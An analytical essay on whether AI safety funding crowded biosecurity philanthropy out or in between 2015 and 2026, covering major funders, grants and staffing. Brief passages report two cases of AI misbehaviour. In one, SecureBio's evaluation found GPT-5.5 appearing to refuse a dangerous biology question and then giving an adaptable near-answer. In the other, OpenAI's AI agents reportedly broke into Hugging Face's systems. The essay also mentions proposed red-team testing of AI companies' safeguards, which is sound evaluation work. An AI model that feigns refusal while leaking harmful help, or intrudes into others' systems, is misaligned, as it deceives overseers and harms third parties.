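Much of this drop also comes from the timing of large grants. The Center for Health Security, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and RAND received most of the 2023 money, but the only published biosecurity grant to them in 2024 was $86,981 for a scholarship program at the Center for Health Security. Published grants to all other recipients rose from about $7 million to about $18 million. This comparison favors 2024 because it leaves out the largest grants of 2023 but keeps the largest of 2024. Even so, the rise is hard to reconcile with a general cut in biosecurity funding. If biosecurity did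 lose money to AI in 2024, it probably lost around $10 million, the amount needed to keep the program at its 2023 level.

Most of the increase in AI funding that year must have come from somewhere else. Global health is one possible source, and Rubens at first thought its funding was being reduced the following year to support AI and other longtermist work. He then replaced his estimate of GiveWell's 2025 grants with GiveWell's own, higher figure and concluded that GiveWell was maintaining its funding.

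### Rubens's breakdown and the groups that shrank

One of Rubens's readers suspected that longtermist money had moved heavily to AI in the last few years, with "some breadcrumbs for pandemics" and almost nothing for other risks. Rubens, who had combined the grant databases of Open Philanthropy, GiveWell, EA Funds and SFF, did a quick breakdown of the longtermist grants. He found that AI had received more money than in the previous five years or so, while other catastrophic risks had received about the same. He concluded that the AI money was either additional or had come at the expense of causes outside catastrophic risk.

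This is the closest thing to a published denial that AI crowded out biosecurity funding. It agrees with the flat four-year average above, but the two are only partly independent because both rely on data on Open Philanthropy's grants.

Another reader said the result didn't match what was happening to organizations. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people if a catastrophe ruins agriculture, had massively downsized. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had also shrunk. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had closed, though not explicitly for lack of money. The reader asked where the funding for these risks was going if it had stayed level.

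Rubens replied that his breakdown used Open Philanthropy's own categories and covered only its grants, not those from SFF or EA Funds. The two accounts are compatible, because Open Philanthropy could have kept its biosecurity spending steady while smaller funders moved to AI. A group that depended on those smaller funders would then have had its funding cut severely.

Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grants went to groups such as the Council on Strategic Risks, SecureBio and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. None of the organizations the reader named works mainly on biosecurity. Their decline is evidence that research on food shortages or on existential risk in general lost support. Biosecurity may have been better protected because it had its own program and staff at the largest funder.

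In another discussion, a commenter associated with ALLFED, who admitted to being biased, argued that effective altruist funders had been wrong to cut support so much for catastrophic risks other than AI. Asked how large the cut was, the commenter named organizations that had shrunk or turned to AI but could not give a figure. People who say AI has crowded out other work generally mean this wider group of causes, not just biosecurity.

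### Why money was not the limit in 2026

Coefficient's budget was clearly not fixed in 2026. It raised that year's funding for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, according to EA Funds. Berger wrote in March that nearly every fund had a higher budget than the year before.

He also acknowledged "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds". AI and biosecurity are separate funds, so a few of these decisions may have been between the two. But a funder that could add $825 million for global health in one year could presumably have found more for biosecurity if its staff had enough good grants ready.

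GiveWell's researchers find and assess grants, so Coefficient can send GiveWell a very large sum with little work by its own program staff. Biosecurity has no equivalent to GiveWell, so its grants depend on Coefficient's small team, and staff time is more likely than money to limit them.

Although its budget grew, biosecurity may still have received less than it would have without AI. AI received $351 million in 2025. If Coefficient had run no AI program and given 5% of that sum to biosecurity, the biosecurity total would have been about $83 million instead of $65 million. Such a shift is plausible because Coefficient places both fields under the same worldview. But Open Philanthropy gave long-term causes such a large share of its capital partly because of AI. Without AI, some of the $351 million would probably have gone to malaria or farm animals, or stayed invested.

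### Competition for grantmakers' time

The best-documented case of AI taking staff time from biosecurity is from 2015, when work on the Future of Life Institute grant slowed Open Philanthropy's search for a biosecurity specialist. With a faster search, Open Philanthropy might have made some of the 2016 biosecurity grants several months earlier.

Since then the two fields have had separate teams, so time spent on AI grants doesn't necessarily reduce the time available for biosecurity. The teams still share a president and the staff who check and pay grants. They also compete for new positions. Berger planned to hire about 70 people across Coefficient in 2026. He called hiring for AI urgent and named biosecurity among the other areas that needed people, but didn't say how many each would get.

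Manifund counts 119 Coefficient Giving staff who work on grants, 43 of them (36%) on AI-focused teams. Coefficient lists eleven people on its biosecurity team, including an operations lead. The team committed more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026, or about $14 million per person. Two more people working at the same pace would have added about $27 million, nearly a fifth more. The true gain would probably be smaller, since the existing team presumably funded the best opportunities first, but even one or two more positions could matter more than the entire 2024 budget dip.

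The biosecurity team's handling of applications also suggests that it is short of time. In its 2026 call, Coefficient Giving asked applicants to start with an expression of interest of at most 500 words, which is quick to write and to read. The team did not promise to reply to everyone who wrote after the deadline. Emily Oehlsen, Coefficient's president, has called staff time the organization's main limit.

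Biosecurity funding still grew despite the shortage of grantmakers. The team exceeded its full-year forecast by 50% with several months left, and biosecurity had grown about as fast as AI in 2025. AI grantmakers were short of time too. In March, Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because creating new organizations takes far more work per dollar at first than expanding existing ones. By September, Coefficient expected AI giving to pass $1 billion, with a single $160 million grant accounting for a good part of the increase. A few very large grants can raise spending even when grantmakers are scarce, and AI had more organizations ready to receive them.

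The AI program has therefore probably slowed biosecurity work by competing for hires and senior staff's attention. The size of the effect depends on how many of the 43 AI positions Coefficient would otherwise have given to biosecurity, which it has not disclosed. Its careers page listed no open roles in either field in mid-October.

### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

The LTFF's managers closed it in August 2026 for reasons that had little to do with biosecurity, although replacing a broad longtermist fund with an AI fund looks like a clear case of conversion. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, one manager explained that few others had funded AI safety when the LTFF began in 2017, but several grantmakers now ran large programs of the same kind. The managers also had other work that seemed more valuable. One of them, Oliver Habryka, had just started Lightcone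 Commons, a platform where several donors pool evaluations and share the cost of grants.

Another reason was friction with the fund's host, the Centre for Effective Altruism. Some of the grants the manager most wanted to make, such as those to individuals, to companies or for work close to policy, were legally complicated. They took a disproportionate amount of time and exposed the charity to risk, and the manager had begun to avoid proposals that the charity would find hard to handle.

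The managers closed the fund instead of passing its name to a new team because they thought its record reflected their own judgment, which a new team would not share. The change from longtermism in general to AI had mostly happened already, and the new fund's rules made it formal by excluding biosecurity projects with no connection to AI.

The LTFF had about $3.7 million left. Its managers set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants and other longtermist projects, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, and about $0.9 million to start the Transformative AI Fund. A biosecurity group that had already applied could still receive funding, but the managers expected most of the money to fund work on advanced AI.

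Biosecurity lost little money from this. According to Manifund, the LTFF gave around $5–6 million a year across all its causes through 2024, and only $1.2 million in 2025. If a tenth of the earlier amount went to biosecurity, the annual loss would be about half a million dollars. The fund's grants to all causes since 2017 total just under $35 million, about as much as Coefficient added to biosecurity in 2025.

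The more serious loss is a place where someone with an untested biosecurity idea could apply for a first small grant. BlueDot Impact has largely filled this gap. Manifund lists three BlueDot programs open to biosecurity applicants: quick grants of up to $20,000, seed grants of $20,000 to $200,000, and grants of up to $200,000 for people changing careers. Halcyon Futures, which helps start new organizations in AI safety, cybersecurity and biosecurity, offers seed grants of up to $3 million. But Coefficient supplies much of BlueDot's money, so biosecurity now depends more on its main funder, even where the lost grants have been replaced.

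### Longview and the other funds

Longview Philanthropy is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund for a different reason. It explains in *Emerging Challenges Fund* that a public fund covering several causes needs sustained attention, and that Longview's strength is advising major donors. The closure removes money from AI safety and nuclear policy as well as biosecurity, so it is not a case of a funder moving from biosecurity to AI.

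The fund had granted just over $3.5 million since August 2022 for work on advanced AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. An equal split among the three would have given biosecurity about $1.2 million in four years, but the real figure may well be lower. Two of the fund's four managers specialized in nuclear weapons and one in AI, and the fourth was Longview's chief executive. The only biological work among the 2025 grants reported in Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* was research on whether AI could speed up misuse.

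Longview Philanthropy points small donors to Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund, which supports work on the same risks. That fund had given money to the Emerging Challenges Fund, which is closing, so some of the closing fund's income may still reach grantees, but more directly.

A change at SFF could have cost biosecurity more, because SFF is much larger. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) put AI at 86% of its recommendations and biosecurity at 7%. SFF reportedly spread its money more widely in the past, but without a similar breakdown of earlier rounds, nobody can say how much of the change came out of biosecurity's share. Ten percentage points of SFF's 2025 total is about $3.4 million, several times the likely loss from the LTFF.

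### People and organizations that moved

People can move from biosecurity to AI even if no funder cuts its biosecurity budget. Funders would then see fewer good biosecurity proposals and might conclude that the field had less worth funding.

EA Funds saw fewer opportunities in biosecurity when it set the new fund's limits, but its lack of in-house expertise could have made good projects harder to find. Coefficient's biosecurity team found over $150 million worth of grants in 2026, so the field was not short of projects that large specialist funders wanted to support.

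The situation may be different for new projects. In November 2026, BlueDot was advertising ten projects for someone to take on with a seed grant, all of them in biosecurity, so money was available for at least some biosecurity ideas that had no founder. BlueDot said it would add AI projects later, so the list does not show that biosecurity had a greater shortage of founders than AI. Ajeya Cotra's advice to generalists to leave AI for biosecurity is better evidence of an imbalance, because she gave it after years of working on AI strategy.

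Higher pay may be drawing people away from biosecurity and into AI safety. Berger wrote that some candidates for Coefficient's jobs could earn millions of dollars a year working on safety at large AI companies. Coefficient was considering raising its own pay and expected to help other AI safety organizations raise theirs. Biosecurity nonprofits may now have to compete with those salaries to hire good operations managers, although virologists and respirator engineers are less likely to get such offers.

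Senior staff have also moved to AI work, including Claire Zabel, who now plans for the early arrival of transformative AI. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who joined in 2019, still works on biosecurity.

Whole organizations can also change direction. The commenter associated with ALLFED listed Global Shield, Good Ancestors and the Institute for Law & AI among groups that had moved almost entirely to AI. Such shifts are hard to count, as Global Shield's funding shows. Its $2.17 million grant from early 2025, for advocacy on global catastrophic risks in general, appears among the biosecurity grants on the Good Ventures website but carries an AI label. If the group still works on pandemics, AI money is paying for some biosecurity work, but if it has stopped, biosecurity has lost an advocate without any change in the biosecurity budget.

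Nobody has counted how many people or groups left biosecurity for AI, or how many AI recruits would otherwise have chosen biosecurity. Growth in the AI workforce alone is a poor measure of biosecurity's losses, because AI attracts many software engineers who might never have considered working on pandemics.

### A verdict for each mechanism and period

The table covers money lost to AI and does not subtract the biosecurity funding that concern about AI has attracted.

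| Mechanism | 2015–2020 | 2021–2023 | 2024 | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | No sign of it; biosecurity usually received more than AI in the years with figures | Unlikely; biosecurity rose in 2022 and 2023 while AI fell | Possible, perhaps around $10M | Unlikely to explain much; both budgets grew quickly |
| Grantmaker time | Yes in 2015, when AI work slowed the search for a biosecurity specialist | No evidence either way | No evidence either way | Likely; possibly tens of millions of dollars, depending on hiring |
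| Donors or funds converting to AI | No clear case | Probably some, as the LTFF drifted toward AI | Probably some | Yes at the LTFF, but small; SFF's shift may have cost more |
| People moving to AI | Unknown | Plausible, but nobody has measured it | Plausible, but nobody has measured it | Likely, with an unknown effect on funding |

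## How concern about AI brought money to biosecurity

The growth of AI safety has drawn some staff time and a few donors away from biosecurity, but concern about AI has also brought biosecurity money. This effect, called crowding in, means that biosecurity receives more than it would have if nobody worried about AI. A grant counts as crowding in if the funder would not have made it without that worry.

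As with crowding out, a comparison of biosecurity funding with and without concern about AI should hold donors' wealth constant. The OpenAI Foundation is rich because of AI's commercial success, but wealth alone doesn't lead a foundation to pay for wastewater sequencing. It could have spent the money on cancer research instead, so its reasons for choosing biosecurity matter.

Some biosecurity grants clearly exist because of concern about AI. The Hewlett Foundation, for example, gave $3.4 million to Stephen Turner and colleagues at the University of Virginia to study how AI models' benchmark scores track real laboratory capabilities, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026). The effect of AI concern on respirator funding is harder to judge, because funders paid for protective equipment before AI was much of a reason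 to. It may explain why funders now want more respirators, but not why they fund them at all.

### Coefficient's 2026 call for proposals

Coefficient's biosecurity team announced its call for proposals on April 1, 2026. The team's announcement, *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity projects* (cwbakerlee, 2026), gave two reasons connected with AI. AI could make it easier for attackers to develop new biological weapons, and capable AI systems might themselves use biotechnology to cause harm. A third reason, which didn't depend on AI, was that well-meaning scientists might create something catastrophic, such as mirror bacteria. The team thought these problems were becoming more urgent, so it wanted to spend more, and faster.

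Coefficient Giving gave examples of projects it might support under each of the call's four funding lines. The table sorts some of them by whether they would make sense without advanced AI.

| Funding line | Makes sense only given AI | Makes sense anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping transmission | None of the examples | Respirators, air filters, disinfectant vapors |
| Technical safeguards and governance | Testing whether AI models can help experts make new pathogens; detecting misuse of AI models | Screening orders for synthetic DNA |
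| Policy and advocacy | Rules for AI models used in biology | Government respirator stockpiles; keeping mirror life out of reach |
| Recruitment and training | None of the examples | Fellowships, matching co-founders, courses on mirror life |

Technical safeguards is the only area that depends heavily on AI. The team wanted evaluations credible enough that an alarming result would unambiguously prompt action, and safeguards that would still work as AI models got better at writing code. One of its ideas was an organization that would regularly test whether a well-funded group could get around the protections at leading AI companies.

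The transmission projects are much more ordinary, and include testing whether household textiles can replace the filters in a homemade air cleaner and whether drug-free nasal sprays reduce the amount of virus in the nose and throat. Coefficient Giving had already supported ProEquip, which works on stockpiling respirators for people who keep critical infrastructure running. Some of this work began before the current alarm about AI. The FTX Future Fund paid for protective equipment research in 2022, and Coefficient, under its old name, gave Blueprint Biosecurity $900,000 in general support in 2024.

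Concern about AI may still have raised the priority of this work. An attacker with AI's help could choose from many pathogens, including new ones, which favors defenses that work against all of them. But mirror bacteria are a similar reason to develop such defenses. The team wanted protection in case dangerous microbes were everywhere in the environment, and a respirator would be useful then whether or not AI was involved.

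Coefficient's biosecurity commitments grew from $30 million in 2024 to over $150 million by early September 2026, but a larger overall budget could account for much of the growth. Biosecurity commitments by September were at least 2.3 times the total for 2025, while Coefficient's funding for GiveWell's recommendations, which include malaria nets, rose nearly sixfold in 2026 for reasons unrelated to concern about AI. The biosecurity team did give AI as a reason to spend faster, so concern about AI very likely brought in some of the money, but any dollar figure would be a guess.

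### The OpenAI Foundation's grant to SecureBio

The evidence is clearer at the OpenAI Foundation, which had no biosecurity program before it began working on what it calls AI resilience. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba explained that OpenAI's early team had thought AI's benefit to society depended mainly on solving the technical problem of aligning it with human intentions. He now considers alignment part of a larger task, because society also needs defenses, including biosecurity, against what people might do with AI.

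Zaremba wants to detect outbreaks early, to improve protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical treatments, and to make it harder for attackers to get expertise, equipment and materials. He prioritizes measures that work against any pathogen, because AI could help people create many different ones.

The largest biosecurity grant known to have come from this program is $17.2 million for SecureBio's detection work. SecureBio's method, metagenomic sequencing, reads the genetic material in a sample without looking for particular organisms. A test for known diseases could miss a pathogen that someone had designed to match none of them.

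SecureBio plans to cut the time between collecting a sample and getting a usable result from fourteen days to three. If infections doubled every three days, an outbreak would grow about thirteenfold in the eleven days saved. SecureBio expects most of the improvement to come from faster transport, automated sample preparation and better data processing, not from new science. It also plans to expand its nasal swab program to three more cities and hire outside consultants to look for ways an attacker could evade the system.

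The grant also pays for more sequencing. SecureBio's laboratory could already process more than 80 samples a week but had been running well below that because flow cells, the consumable parts in which a sequencing machine reads DNA, cost too much. Grantmakers' time may be the main limit on biosecurity funding overall, but a lack of money was limiting this laboratory's sequencing.

This grant almost certainly passes the test. The talks that led to it began in May 2025 with Yo Shavit, who was then working on national security policy at OpenAI and thinking about models that could help attackers create pandemics. Shavit and Zaremba later moved to the OpenAI Foundation and continued the discussions there. An equally rich foundation without that worry might well have spent the money on medicine, as the OpenAI Foundation does in its other science programs.

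The new $17.2 million grant also came at a useful time. SecureBio had built much of its system with Coefficient's support, but in April 2026 Coefficient's team placed this kind of sequencing outside its core priorities. The new grant is more than twice the $7.4 million that Open Philanthropy had given in its two grants to SecureBio and its Nucleic Acid Observatory. There is no evidence that Coefficient lowered the priority of sequencing because it expected another funder to step in, but if it did, the field gained less than the full $17.2 million.

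The OpenAI Foundation has disclosed less about this program than about its others. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) names several of the projects sharing more than $125 million for scientific datasets, and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) lists all 163 nonprofits that will share $50 million for community work. But in October the AI resilience entry on the foundation's home page still linked only to Zaremba's essay, and outsiders know about the detection grant because SecureBio announced it. If the grant was part of the more than $130 million that the foundation was finalizing in June, as the timing suggests, it accounts for at most 13% of that money. Most of the rest could have gone to biosecurity, or almost none of it.

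### SecureBio's doubts about the money

SecureBio also tests AI models, including OpenAI's, for biological risks. When a member of its detection team first shared notes on the talks with OpenAI, colleagues mainly responded that the company could start by not making models that can help create pandemics. The staff member thought this was largely fair. But other companies were advancing just as quickly, so the world would need better defenses even if OpenAI stopped.

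One of the staff member's two main worries was that the money might make SecureBio less willing to criticize OpenAI. The foundation is legally separate from the company, but its endowment is a stake of about a quarter in it, and their boards are almost identical.

SecureBio responded by separating its AI work from its detection work. Its AI team has its own leadership and budget, and the grant can pay only for detection. The foundation gets no control over what anyone at SecureBio publishes, and Shavit himself wanted to check that SecureBio's policies on this were strong enough.

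A better reason for confidence is that SecureBio published its concerns about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 while the foundation was still deciding on the grant. When SecureBio's AI team tested the model in April 2026, it found, among other problems, that the model sometimes appeared to refuse a dangerous question and then gave a closely related answer that an attacker could easily adapt.

One critical report can't rule out a gradual softening, which the staff member considered the more realistic danger. SecureBio already had closer financial ties to OpenAI, which had paid for the GPT-5.5 evaluation, as AI companies typically do. A grant to a different division adds to that existing problem. The staff member promised to speak out, and resign if necessary, if anyone used the detection money to pressure the AI team.

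The other worry was that better defenses might encourage AI companies to take more risks. The staff member thought this effect was real but small. Companies have stronger reasons to keep their safeguards, including legal liability and reputation, and earlier detection would limit only part of the damage from one kind of attack. The same argument would also favor making the world more vulnerable so that others felt they had to act, which seemed absurd.

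The staff member worried most that OpenAI could point to the grant as proof that it was dealing with the danger, and so escape pressure to do something more demanding. SecureBio can't prevent this by separating its budgets. The staff member responded by asking the public to keep up the pressure on AI companies and to support regulation, which is sensible but leaves the problem to other people.

### Smaller funders, companies and governments

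BlueDot Impact, which makes small grants in both fields, has raised $71 million, according to Manifund, but there is no breakdown of its $9.15 million in grants by field. Even if half went to biosecurity, that would be about $4.6 million, or 3% of what Coefficient committed to biosecurity by early September 2026. Coefficient handed its program for people changing careers over to BlueDot in September, so some of BlueDot's future grants will replace older ones rather than bring new money to the field.

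Few grantmakers work only on biosecurity. Sentinel Bio is one, but without figures for its yearly giving, it is impossible to tell whether concern about AI has led it to give more.

Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that designs science programs for donors, is running a biosecurity accelerator with Coefficient's support. Participants develop large proposals for research or for creating markets in protective technology. Renaissance cites a count of fewer than 200 people worldwide working full-time to reduce catastrophic risks from engineered pathogens. Coefficient's biosecurity commitments in the first eight months of 2026 equal more than $750,000 per person. Much of that will pay for equipment or for work in later years, but funding could plausibly grow faster than the number of people able to use it. If so, an accelerator may help more than another large grant to an existing group.

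AI companies have also put their own money into biosecurity, separately from the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI led a $15 million investment round in Red Queen Bio, a startup that works on defenses against AI-enabled bioweapons, according to The Star's *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* (2025). A month earlier, OpenAI had backed Valthos, which makes biosecurity software. It also gave the Nuclear Threat Initiative a grant for an international system to share information about biological threats from AI, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used*.

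*UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that the UK government is also putting £100 million into a new AI biosecurity laboratory, and that OpenAI and Anthropic will add up to £200 million. The companies' share consists of credits and access to models, which can't be used to pay researchers' salaries.

This private investment and government funding shows that the crowding in extends well beyond longtermist funders. The British contribution alone is larger than what Coefficient committed to biosecurity in 2024 and 2025 combined. None of this money belongs in the split between AI safety and biosecurity philanthropy, since investors hope for a return and governments spend taxpayers' money.

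### A tilt toward threats from AI

Donors who come to biosecurity through AI may prefer projects that involve AI. The LTFF's successor requires a link to AI, and Hewlett's grant is about AI models. A group working on flu or food supplies could find that donors are no more interested in its work, even though the field has more money.

Some critics also think AI-related projects are the wrong ones to favor. One commentator argued that controls on AI models are unlikely to work, because openly released models are only a few months behind the best ones and anyone can remove their safeguards in minutes for less than $50. The commentator saw evaluations as useful mainly for alarming politicians, and thought masks, clean air and secure supply chains were more likely to save lives. Coefficient's team evidently takes the problem seriously, since its call invited research on how fast open models are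 catching up in abilities relevant to bioweapons.

The argument is strongest against relying on AI safeguards alone. An imperfect safeguard could still stop a less capable attacker or give people more time to build physical defenses, and DNA screening applies whichever model the attacker used. But if open models catch up within months, a funder who wants lasting protection should favor respirators over evaluations.

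So far the tilt looks mild among the largest funders. Three of Coefficient's four funding lines would mostly make sense without AI, and the OpenAI Foundation's known grant pays for a system that could also detect a natural outbreak. Coefficient places rapid diagnostics and protection against attacks on agriculture outside its core priorities, but there is no sign that concern about AI is the reason.

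### Dependence on AI fortunes

*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) argues that independent scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on the value of AI companies. Stan's example is Redwood Research, which is funded by Coefficient. OpenAI brought Redwood in to investigate after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Biosecurity groups that evaluate models have the same problem. For example, SecureBio evaluates Anthropic's models, and some of its funding comes from Anthropic employees.

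Coefficient has tried to limit one such conflict. Owning shares in the AI and biosecurity companies it invests in could give it a financial interest in the policies it funds people to study. Since October 2026, its standard practice has therefore been to donate any such shares immediately to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. In *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), the foundation says the donations are meant to keep Coefficient's AI policy work independent, and warns donors that the shares will produce no cash for some time.

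Under the policy, Coefficient can back a vaccine or DNA screening company without profiting if it succeeds. Any returns leave biosecurity, however, so the profits from a successful investment would pay for mosquito nets instead of more respirators. The policy covers only shares that Coefficient receives through its own investments, but a gift from someone who got rich at an AI company would raise the same question about independence. Astralis, the British foundation that funds AI safety, has a stricter rule and takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. A biosecurity funder could do the same, but it would give up a large and growing source of donations.

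Berger expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. That is four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the two listings to create the world's largest charitable organizations. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Nobody knows how much of this money will go to biosecurity.

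The value of these pledges moves with the stock market. A nonprofit that hires scientists based on a pledge of shares could have trouble paying them after a bad year for the market.

The OpenAI Foundation is less fragile than the FTX Future Fund was, because it owns an endowment, while the Future Fund relied on its donors to keep giving. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in late 2025, which would make the foundation's stake of roughly a quarter worth $125 billion, more than a hundred times what it plans to commit in a year. The stake could lose half its value without forcing any cuts, though the foundation might have to sell shares when their price is low.

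A slump could also weaken the reason for giving. If AI proved less capable than investors had hoped, donors might worry less about AI-designed pathogens just as they had less to give. Groups working on natural pandemics or mirror bacteria would lose funding too, although those threats would be no smaller. Biosecurity has some protection because its largest funder still draws mainly on a fortune made at Facebook, but the value of Facebook's parent company, Meta, now depends partly on AI too.
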